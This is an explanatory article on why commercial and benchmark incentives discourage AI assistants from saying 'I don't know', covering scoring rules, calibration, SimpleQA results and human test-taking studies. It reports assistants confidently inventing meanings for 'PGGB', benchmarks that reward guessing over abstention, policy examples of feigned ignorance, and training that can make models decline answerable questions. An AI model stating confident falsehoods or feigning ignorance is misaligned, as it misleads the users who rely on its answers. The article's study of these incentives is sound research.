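# Commercial incentives that discourage AI assistants from saying "I don't know"

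## What it means for an AI assistant to abstain

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that writes each reply roughly a word at a time. When the assistant lacks an answer, it can guess or abstain. To abstain is to decline to answer because it does not know or is not sure enough.

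Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that on 11 November 2025 they asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know. Claude's answer does not fit the letters. The Production Guild of Great Britain, which appears in one of the paper's diagrams, does. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, also gave wrong answers. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) list two of them in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT in March 2026: "Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E)" and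 "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", a body that does not exist.

One question put to a handful of models cannot show how often assistants do this. But none of them said "I don't know" or asked for more context, though either reply would have been truthful.

### Abstention and its neighbours

Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it broadly as any refusal to answer a query. Its framework scores three things between 0 and 1: whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its reply, and whether the question and reply accord with human values. If any score is zero, the system abstains completely. This definition suits engineers who want to know when an assistant should withhold an answer for any reason, but it is less well suited to studying incentives because it groups not knowing an answer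 with being forbidden to give one.

A policy refusal is a reply that declines to answer because the provider (the company that builds or sells the assistant) judges the subject harmful or sensitive. The provider's reasons are safety, law and reputation, so they apply even if the assistant could answer correctly, as it might if asked how to make a nerve agent. Abstention, by contrast, depends on the chance of being wrong. If a provider cut its policy refusals and raised its abstentions by the same amount, a single count of "refusals" would stay the same.

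An assistant's wording does not always show whether it is abstaining or withholding information. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to answer as if ignorant in the rare cases where even a refusal would reveal protected information. Two of the document's worked examples approve replies that read like abstentions but are not. In one, a user seeks confirmation that certain chemicals combine into a weapon, and the approved reply begins with the assistant saying it is not aware of any such use. In the other, a business wants to conceal that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is that Fred is not sure.

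A hedged answer gives the user something specific but expresses doubt about it, such as "possibly the Production Guild of Great Britain, but I am not certain". Graders disagree about whether such replies count as abstentions. Wen and colleagues call it partial abstention when a model gives a disclaimer and then guesses anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that models ought not to answer directly, instructs a judge model to accept "I am not sure", other signs of high uncertainty, or an objection to the question itself. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies a stricter and simpler test, under which an abstention gives no specific answer. The stricter test is more useful here because a user can act on any specific answer, however much doubt surrounds it. ChatGPT's reply about PGGB, for example, noted that the letters can mean different things in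 different contexts, then supplied an invented meaning without warning that it might be false.

An assistant that asks a clarifying question usually lacks a fact about the user. Asked for the roster of "the giants", it cannot tell whether the person means the baseball team in San Francisco, the football team in New York or the baseball team in Tokyo, though it may know all three rosters. OpenAI wanted the assistant to ask in that case, but for a question about colleges in Rochester it preferred that the assistant assume Rochester, New York, and state the assumption. The general advice in that edition was to make an attempt unless a wrong assumption would cause too much trouble or the task was too unclear. Asking and abstaining overlap somewhat, and Kalai and colleagues count a request for context among the ways an assistant could have abstained over PGGB. They still differ, because once the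 user has supplied the context, the assistant must either answer or abstain.

In a hand-over, the assistant passes the matter to a person. It may do this because it lacks the authority to act, as when a shop's assistant tells a customer that only staff in the store can approve a refund. It may also do this because the answer is uncertain, and in that case the hand-over is an abstention. It gives the user another way to get an answer, but it takes up someone's time.

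### Hallucination, confidence and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently, though usage varies. Horokh and Rizzo apply the word to any false information in a model's output. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also includes unsupported and self-contradictory text, and reserves "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without the knowledge to support them and that may change between attempts. OpenAI reports such a case, in which its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles.

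A hallucination is a falsehood stated with confidence, but in practice it is easy to overlook the confidence requirement. If the correct year is 1921, answering "1912" without qualification is a hallucination, while "Probably 1912, but check" is only an error. A grader who marks answers only as right or wrong records both the same way, and OpenAI itself treats the error rate on a factual quiz as the hallucination rate.

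Confidence can mean an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, or the assurance that the wording conveys to a reader. Engineers can get the estimate by using the probabilities the model assigns to words, asking the model for a percentage, or having it answer several times and checking whether the answers agree. DeepSeek's reply about PGGB began "Of course!", which sounds confident but doesn't indicate how likely the answer was to be correct.

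An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the first hundred answers and about 60 of the second hundred are right. If the counts are 70 and 45, it is overconfident. Comparing averages is not enough. An assistant with 60 right answers in the 90% group and 90 in the 60% group has an average confidence of 75% and is right 75% of the time, but its stated confidence is off by 30 points in both groups. Confidence therefore has to match accuracy at each level, a requirement that Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. People judge weather forecasters the same way, expecting rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

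A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong is perfectly calibrated if it always attaches 0% confidence to its answers. But calibrated confidence can help a model decide when to abstain. In the well-calibrated case above, answering everything yields 150 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. Abstaining on the 60% group leaves 90 correct and 10 wrong, so the user avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. Whether that is better for the user depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

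### From training text to paying customers

Somebody sets that price at every stage of an assistant's production, often without meaning to.

Building an AI assistant begins with pretraining, in which engineers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The text isn't labeled true or false, so the model learns what a plausible continuation looks like. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. A model trained on thousands of sentences of the form "she was born on" will complete a new one with a date, whether or not that person's date appeared in the text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, the model at this stage should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. By their analysis, removing errors from the text and adding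 expressions of ignorance would not fix this. The people who assemble the text do decide how many such expressions it contains, but a 2024 survey by Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention at the pretraining stage.

Next the engineers train the model on sample replies and on ratings from people or automatic graders, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The people who write the sample replies and instruct the raters can decide explicitly how to treat abstention. Wen and colleagues describe projects that replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" before training on them, and others that set the reward for abstaining above the reward for an error. Such training can go too far, leaving a model that declines questions it could have answered. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, believes that ordinary practice errs in the other direction.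 In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on their joint work, he argued that this later training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake, in which case a guess can score higher than abstaining but never lower. He described the work as entirely theoretical, so the talk is better evidence of what such a penalty would encourage than of how many companies apply it.

The next stage is selection. Developers compare candidate models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with fixed marking rules, and use the same scores to choose data, model designs and training methods. Each benchmark's author decides how to mark an abstention, and by Kalai and colleagues' count, most popular benchmarks give it no more credit than a wrong answer. Their explanation of why hallucination persists is based only on this stage. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for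 OpenAI, which sells one of the assistants in the PGGB example. This is a reason to notice that they say little about what providers gain commercially from a model that always answers, but not to doubt their argument about marking, which anyone can check against the benchmarks' own rules.

On release, the provider adds standing instructions, tools such as web search, and perhaps a route to human staff, and it may also publish a policy. OpenAI says that under its Model Spec, admitting uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues call the resulting ranking (correct answer, then no answer, then wrong answer) vague. They are right, because an assistant that guesses at one chance in ten and one that waits until it is 90% sure could both be following it. OpenAI has since rewritten the document around five values, as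 announced in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Finally, the product has to make money through subscriptions, usage fees, advertising or contracts with other businesses. At this stage, customers rather than a written marking scheme determine the value of an abstention, by renewing, complaining or leaving. The provider can use what it learns from them in the next round of training.

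### The claims to test

The suspicion that commerce discourages "I don't know" combines three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Benchmarks reward guessing, so that a model which abstains when unsure scores below an otherwise equal model which guesses.
2. Users and raters reward confidence, preferring an assured reply to a hedged one or an abstention even when the assured reply is no more likely to be right.
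3. Providers earn more by answering, because customers use, keep or pay for an assistant that always has something to offer.

The claims about benchmarks, about users and raters, and about earnings need different evidence. Anyone can test the claim about benchmarks by reading the marking rules and working out the best strategy under them. Testing the claim about users and raters requires experiments in which people judge replies that differ in confidence but not in accuracy. The claim about earnings could be tested by comparing revenue and customer retention under more and less cautious versions of the same product, but the companies that hold those figures have little reason to publish them. Evidence for the first two claims cannot establish the third, because a benchmark can favour guessing while customers punish it, and a person who prefers the confident reply in a five-minute comparison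 may cancel a subscription after acting on a confident reply that was wrong.

That last case points to the opposite possibility, that wrong answers lead to enough lost customers, refunds, legal claims or reputational damage to make abstention more profitable than guessing. This may well vary by market. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A provider that sells to building managers might therefore lose a contract by guessing, while one whose customers mostly ask about acronyms might lose very little.

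## Scoring rules and the point at which guessing pays

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same score. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model can raise its score by guessing even if it knows very little. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can name a day of the year and be right about once in 365 tries. Over 1,000 such questions, it would score nearly 3 points on average and make about 997 false statements, and it would still outrank a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

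Kalai and colleagues prove the general version. They assume that the list of plausible replies is finite and that the grader would accept at least one reply that is not an abstention. The probabilities that these replies would be accepted therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has a probability above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof does not depend on how the model works. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the same research applies the result to assistants that search the web, which still score better on average by guessing when the search fails to settle the question.

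### Adding a penalty for errors

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. A correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That fraction is the answer threshold, t. An examiner can also start from the threshold and work back to the penalty, since L = t/(1 − t).

| Error penalty (L) | Answer threshold (t) | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right | Expected score of an answer with a 95% chance |
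|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The penalty has to grow steeply to push the threshold towards certainty. Moving t from 0.9 to 0.99 takes L from 9 to 99. (The preprint pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which is a slip. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 paper, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

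When a wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), the average score per question is the net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero. An assistant that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20, has a net score of 20%. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 for this measure. They consider the resulting 50% confidence threshold arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not appropriate for every question.

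On a multiple-choice test with four options, a penalty of one-third of a point per wrong answer is enough to ensure that blind guessing gains nothing on average, because the guesser is right a quarter of the time and the break-even probability t is 0.25. Examiners have long used similar penalties, and OpenAI lists India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT among the exams that have had them.

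Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, adding L to each score gives 1 + L, L and 0. Dividing by 1 + L then gives 1, t and 0, where t = L/(1 + L). Because every score is changed in the same way, the best strategy and the ranking of any two models on the same questions stay the same. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know".

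Kalai and colleagues mostly used the credit version in their experiments because its incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. A small trial suggested the models performed about equally well with the penalty wording. The researchers present neither version as new, and cite C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

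### Two models on SimpleQA

The size of the penalty can determine which of two real models looks better. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four attempts by OpenAI's models got it wrong, so error rates on SimpleQA don't indicate error rates in ordinary use. A separate language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged.

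Kalai and colleagues gave the test to two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, without telling the models how it would be marked. The last three columns below show the models' scores with the error penalties applied, in points per 100 questions. The bottom row shows the scores of an imaginary program that always replies "I don't know".

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
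|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 | −171.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 | −670.6 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini gives 4.6 more correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5-mini, but it also makes 56.0 more errors, or about twelve additional errors for each additional correct answer. If L is the penalty for each error, the two models tie when 20.6 − 76.8L equals 16.0 − 20.8L, which happens at L = 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. o4-mini is therefore the better model only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

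In slightly different figures that OpenAI had published earlier, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, while the GPT-5 model was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. With those figures, the GPT-5 model overtakes o4-mini at an even smaller penalty for wrong answers, about 0.04.

GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, leads but is still unreliable. Only about 43% of the answers it gave were right, so its net score falls below zero once L passes 0.77. Above that value, the program that always abstains beats both models.

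Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with an open rubric, in which the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The models were told that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. The results for o4-mini barely changed, at 20.2% right, 79.3% wrong and 0.4% abstained. GPT-5-mini was now the more accurate of the two, so its lower accuracy in the first test had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

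After the change, GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Roughly 9% of the additional answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of those it gave before. For any user with a threshold above 10%, declining to answer had been the right choice in most cases.

According to OpenAI's preprint, developers can't build a single model that is best in general if the penalty for errors is unstated (unless the model is always right), because a model that suits a low confidence threshold will answer too often for a high one. Stating the threshold in each question would in principle allow one model to be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

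Some formulas reward guessing above a certain confidence without stating the threshold. Wei and colleagues summarised SimpleQA results with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n unanswered questions, it equals 2c/(2c + 2i + n). This score can still reward guessing, even though a wrong answer lowers it more than an abstention does. Wei and colleagues show, crediting Kalai for the point, that a guess with a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected F-score. Comparing the formula with and without one more answer puts the actual threshold lower, at about half the model's current F-score. A model scoring 38% therefore raises its expected score by giving any answer that is more than about 19% likely to be right.

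This affected the published rankings. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 38.2% of questions and wrong on 60.8%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 28.9% and wrong on 36.1%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0. Claude had the higher net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong), −7.2 against −22.6, and it stays ahead at any penalty above about 0.38 points per wrong answer. Wei and colleagues say that a fixed penalty for errors has no such loophole, though its size has to be chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

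### Asking for a probability instead

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, but the examiner learns only whether the confidence was above or below it. To learn the confidence itself, the examiner can ask for a probability and score that, but it is hard to choose a formula that doesn't reward exaggeration.

Meteorologists had this problem long before AI developers did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", forecasting something other than what they expected because it would score better. Marking each forecast by its distance from the truth doesn't solve the problem. Under such a rule, a forecaster who gives a statement a 70% chance loses 0.3 points if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. If she believes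 70%, she loses 0.42 points on average by reporting 70%, but only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, makes the same objection to such rules in exams, because a student who is 85% sure and one who is 51% sure both do best by claiming certainty, and they get the same mark.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a report that became a journal article in 2007, traces the general idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. It also gives a rigorous version of a result associated with John McCarthy (1956) and L. J. Savage (1971), which describes every proper scoring rule for a finite set of outcomes.

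When there are only two outcomes, the result can be shown by plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against her true probability p. Under a strictly proper rule, this curve bends upwards like a bowl. A forecaster who always reports a fixed number r gets one score if the event happens and another if it does not, so her expected score is a straight line in p. The line touches the curve at p = r and lies below it everywhere else, so reporting anything other than her true probability lowers her expected score.

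Brier's rule squares the distance. Let r be the stated probability that an answer is right. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, and lower is better. (Brier's original adds up the penalties for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

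Once the forecaster's knowledge is fixed, so is the last term, p(1 − p), and she controls only (r − p)². That term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the only best strategy. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

Honesty alone does not produce a good score. Brier gives ten actual forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to give the long-run average, 30%, every time, which is about as close as a forecaster can come to saying "I don't know" under this rule. That would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they put high probabilities on the rainy occasions and low ones on most of the others.

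The logarithmic rule, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to Good, uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The score is ln r if the answer is right and ln(1 − r) if it is wrong, where ln is the natural logarithm. These scores are zero at best and otherwise negative. Setting the slope of the expected score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), to zero gives r = p again, so this rule is also strictly proper. Engineers use it in pretraining to score the probability the model gave to the next word, and OpenAI's preprint gives this as a reason models tend to be well calibrated at that stage.

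The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. The table shows each rule's penalty for a wrong answer, with the sign of the logarithmic score reversed so that larger numbers are worse.

| Stated confidence in the wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.360 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

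Raising confidence in a falsehood from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 0.02 to the penalty under the Brier rule, but 2.3 under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic penalty for an error made with complete certainty is infinite, so no number of correct answers can offset it.

Bickel used the logarithmic rule to mark real exams. His students assigned probabilities to four options on each of 15 questions, and he scaled the scores so that a perfect paper earned 100 and spreading the probability evenly earned zero. Giving the right option one chance in a thousand lost the student about 27 points on that question. Giving it no chance produced a score of minus infinity, and the student had to drop the course or fail it. Students could choose in advance to have every zero probability replaced with a small number they had picked. Bickel regards the severity as an advantage because people who are certain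 are sometimes wrong, and he wanted students to learn that before they graduated.

### From a probability to a decision

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster reason to report 80% when she believes 80%, but whether an assistant that is 80% sure should answer depends on a separate threshold, t. If an error harms the user as much as a correct answer helps, t is 0.5 and the assistant should answer. If an error harms the user nine times as much as a correct answer helps, t is 0.9 and the assistant, still 80% sure, should abstain.

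A result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, makes the connection exact. In a hypothetical large group of users, everyone sees the same stated probability r, and each user acts on the answer if r is above a personal threshold q. A user loses q by acting on a wrong answer and 1 − q by ignoring a right one. These are the same trade-offs as under an error penalty, with every amount divided by 1 + L.

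Suppose the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the answer is wrong, everyone with a threshold below r has acted on it, and the average loss across all users is r²/2. If the answer is right, everyone with a threshold above r has ignored it, and the average loss is (1 − r)²/2. Both losses are half the Brier penalty, so the Brier rule measures how well a stated probability serves users whose thresholds are spread evenly, and it does not imply any single threshold. The logarithmic rule gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, including those of users who want near-certainty before they act, which is why it penalizes confident errors so heavily.

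An error penalty gives a model reason to reveal only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. The penalty is proper, because a model can't gain by misreporting which side it is on, but it isn't strictly proper. With a 75% threshold, for example, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both just answer. Ordinary accuracy reveals even less about confidence. Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, since it rewards a forecaster for naming the most likely answer but not for disclosing how likely that answer is.

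An assistant could in theory avoid choosing between answering and abstaining by always giving an answer with a probability attached. According to OpenAI's preprint, this would lead to odd replies, such as being "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Kalai and colleagues add that some users disregard warnings of low confidence, and that withholding the answer may be better for them. Somebody then has to pick the confidence threshold for answering, which means deciding how heavily to penalize errors and abstentions.

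### Where the theory stops

OpenAI's preprint acknowledges that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the people involved. A single penalty L also ignores that an invented elevator limit is a worse error than an invented acronym. Real users seldom state a threshold when they ask a question, so an assistant that does well under open rubrics may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

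The formula for t counts an abstention as zero, but a user who gets no answer may have to spend an hour finding one. If abstaining loses s points, answering has the higher expected score when p is above (L − s)/(1 + L). With L = 1, raising s from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%. The case for abstaining is therefore weakest where people have no other source of answers, unless errors there are also unusually harmful.

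The derivation also assumes that the person answering wants the highest average score. Someone who feels each lost point twice as keenly as each point gained will treat L = 1 as if it were L = 2, and will answer only if she is at least 67% sure. Caution makes no difference when there is no penalty, because a guess can never score less than an abstention. Attitudes to risk also distort the probabilities people report under proper scoring rules. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concludes that an examiner must know everything that shapes a person's attitude to uncertainty to infer the person's beliefs from such a rule. The distortion may be small when there are many questions and the stakes on each are low. Bickel calculates that under the logarithmic rule, hedging should lower a stated probability by no more than 0.03 if the stakes per question are low relative to a student's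 tolerance for risk.

Competition for first place is harder to correct for. Suppose two forecasters both believe that a statement is 70% likely to be true, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie. If one reports 100% instead, her expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.30, but she has a 70% chance of winning outright. Error penalties can fail in the same way. Suppose a contestant is one point behind on the last question, has a 30% chance of being right, and would lose L = 3 points for a wrong answer. Guessing has an expected score of −1.8, but it gives him a 30% chance of a tie, while abstaining guarantees defeat.

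Bickel cites a 2007 paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler, who showed that competition between two forecasters under the quadratic rule should push both towards more extreme reports. He saw no sign in his own exam data that this was a significant problem among students. For AI developers, the effect remains theoretical. A leaderboard resembles a prize contest if customers look only at the top entry, although luck affects an average over SimpleQA's 4,326 questions much less than it affects a single forecast.

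## How people behave when "don't know" is an option

A test-taker who knows her chance of being right, and acts on it, will answer whenever that chance is above the answer threshold. Examiners and pollsters have observed for decades how people actually choose. Many abstain even when answering would raise their expected score, and how many do so depends on the wording of the question, the penalty and the person.

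### Formula scoring

When multiple-choice tests came into wide use, educators complained that examinees could gain marks by luck, and that scores were higher than on comparable short-answer tests. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching module for American test designers, describes the remedy. A correct answer earns 1 point, an omitted question earns 0, and a wrong answer on a question with k choices costs 1/(k − 1). Someone who picks blindly is right one time in k, so the expected score is

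1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0

That is only an average. On a test of 40 four-choice questions, about one in five blind guessers would score more than four points above or below zero.

A penalty of this size puts the answer threshold at 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right, so any real knowledge makes answering worthwhile. An examinee who rules out some of the k options and guesses among the remaining m has an expected score of (k − m)/(m(k − 1)), which is positive because m is smaller than k. In one of Frary's examples, a student who can eliminate one wrong choice on each of 15 four-choice questions gains 1⅔ points on average by guessing.

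Early test instructions told examinees not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick B. Davis objected in 1967 that people who disobeyed would tend to outscore equally able people who obeyed. Later instructions usually told examinees to guess whenever they could eliminate an option.

If everyone followed that advice and luck evened out, formula scoring would rank people in the same order as number-right scoring, which counts correct answers. On a test of N questions with k options each, the expected formula score would be k/(k − 1) times the expected number right, minus N/(k − 1), and this conversion doesn't change the order. The benefit of the penalty therefore has to come from persuading people to skip blind guesses, which removes some luck from the scores.

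Examinees differ in how readily they skip questions. Some skip because they believe the penalty for wrong answers makes guessing lower their score on average, and others because they are timid. Frary notes that such people tend to score lower than their knowledge warrants, except for those with false beliefs about the material, who gain by skipping. Motives can be hard to identify. *Shut Up And Guess*, a forum post, describes a friend who objected to guessing on moral grounds but guessed freely on a test without a penalty. The writer suspected that the friend had really been afraid of losing points.

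Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, examined formula scoring as a problem in decision theory and questioned the usual assumptions about what test-takers know and want. They endorsed number-right scoring, which counts only right answers, because it discourages omissions and holds up better when people have different motives or misjudge their own uncertainty. The College Board adopted the same practice for the SAT, the American university entrance exam, in 2016, when it dropped the quarter-point penalty for wrong answers.

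### What lies behind a student's "don't know"

The size of the distortion depends on how well people would have done on the questions they skipped. A timid student loses nothing on average by skipping a question if their guess would have been no better than chance.

In *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, Muijtjens and colleagues (1999) gave medical students at Maastricht University true-false tests with a "don't know" option at the end of a second-year and a third-year module. The students then replaced every "don't know" with an answer. These forced answers were right about 55% of the time, which was 4.5 and 5.9 percentage points above chance on the two tests. Answering everything raised the average net score by 2.5 and 3.4 points, compared with a standard deviation of 11 points between students. Choosing "don't know" therefore lowered scores modestly on average, and most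 for the students least willing to guess.

The "don't know" option also improved reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently a test's questions rank the same people. Reliability was 0.72 and 0.74 with the option and 0.66 on both tests without it. The improvement shrank when the researchers kept only questions close to the core of the module, where students presumably had less need to guess.

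The benefit should be larger on progress tests, because they cover the whole curriculum but students take them from their first year, when they cannot answer most of the questions. The Dutch medical schools also had an educational reason for offering a question mark as an answer. *The progress test of medicine* argues that students should learn that they cannot know everything.

Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, ran a randomised experiment with 337 Dutch radiology residents. They split a 200-question true-false test into two similar halves, A and B. One group took A with a "don't know" option and a one-point penalty for errors, then B with neither. The other group took B with the option and A without it. The numbers of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the published averages, assuming that residents answered every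 question when they couldn't decline.

| | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, option offered | 52.5% | 21.0% | 26.4% | 31.5 |
| Half A, no option | 65.4% | 34.6% | 0% | 30.8 |
| Half B, option offered | 52.3% | 18.0% | 29.8% | 34.3 |
| Half B, no option | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 35.0 |

Removing the "don't know" option replaced about 28 abstentions per 100 questions with 14 right answers and 14 wrong ones. So as a group, the residents had been abstaining on questions where they would have done no better than a coin flip.

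Ravesloot and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the option distorts scores considerably. Training length, gender and test half explained 33% of the variation in formula scores. Number-right scores, their measure of knowledge, explained a further 27%, and use of "don't know" another 8%. Among people of the same sex with equal training and equal number-right scores, each additional 10 points of "don't know" use was associated with a formula score about 3.9 points lower for men and 2.5 points lower for women. Women chose the option slightly more often but used it better, and the net difference between the sexes was not significant.

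The 8% may overstate the effect of boldness. Reliability averaged 0.62 without the option and 0.74 with it, so the number-right score was a noisy measure of what each resident knew. Residents who knew less also chose "don't know" more often, so some of what looks like caution could be a lack of knowledge that the noisier test didn't measure. The averages in the table also suggest this, though they could hide losses among particular residents, and the researchers found that more knowledgeable residents lost more by choosing "don't know".

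In 2022 the Dutch schools dropped the question mark and moved to a computer test that adapts its difficulty to each student and requires an answer every time. A much larger study, *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025), followed 5,914 students across the change. Among first-years with the same score on the old test, those who had used the question mark one standard deviation more scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new one. The advantage fell to 0.22 by the fifth year, and within subgroups of fifth-years it mostly reversed. This fits the idea that cautious beginners had known more than their old scores showed, but the schools changed the whole test at once, and the researchers had no direct measure of anyone's caution.

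### Who skips, and what it costs them

Economists have studied willingness to guess mainly by comparing men and women. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave 406 people in the Boston area practice questions from the SAT II history tests, with and without a penalty for wrong answers. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty. When there was one, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, though the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored significantly lower than people with the same knowledge who answered them.

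The pattern also appears when examiners reward blank answers instead of penalising wrong ones, two schemes that can be made mathematically equivalent. *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel) analysed about 10,000 maths tests on which wrong answers always scored 0. An omitted question scored 0 in one half of the test and 1 point in the other. When omission earned a point, girls and women omitted significantly more questions than boys and men, which lowered their scores. The gap was larger among more able participants.

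The stakes were higher in Chile, which removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high performers and in maths, social science and chemistry.

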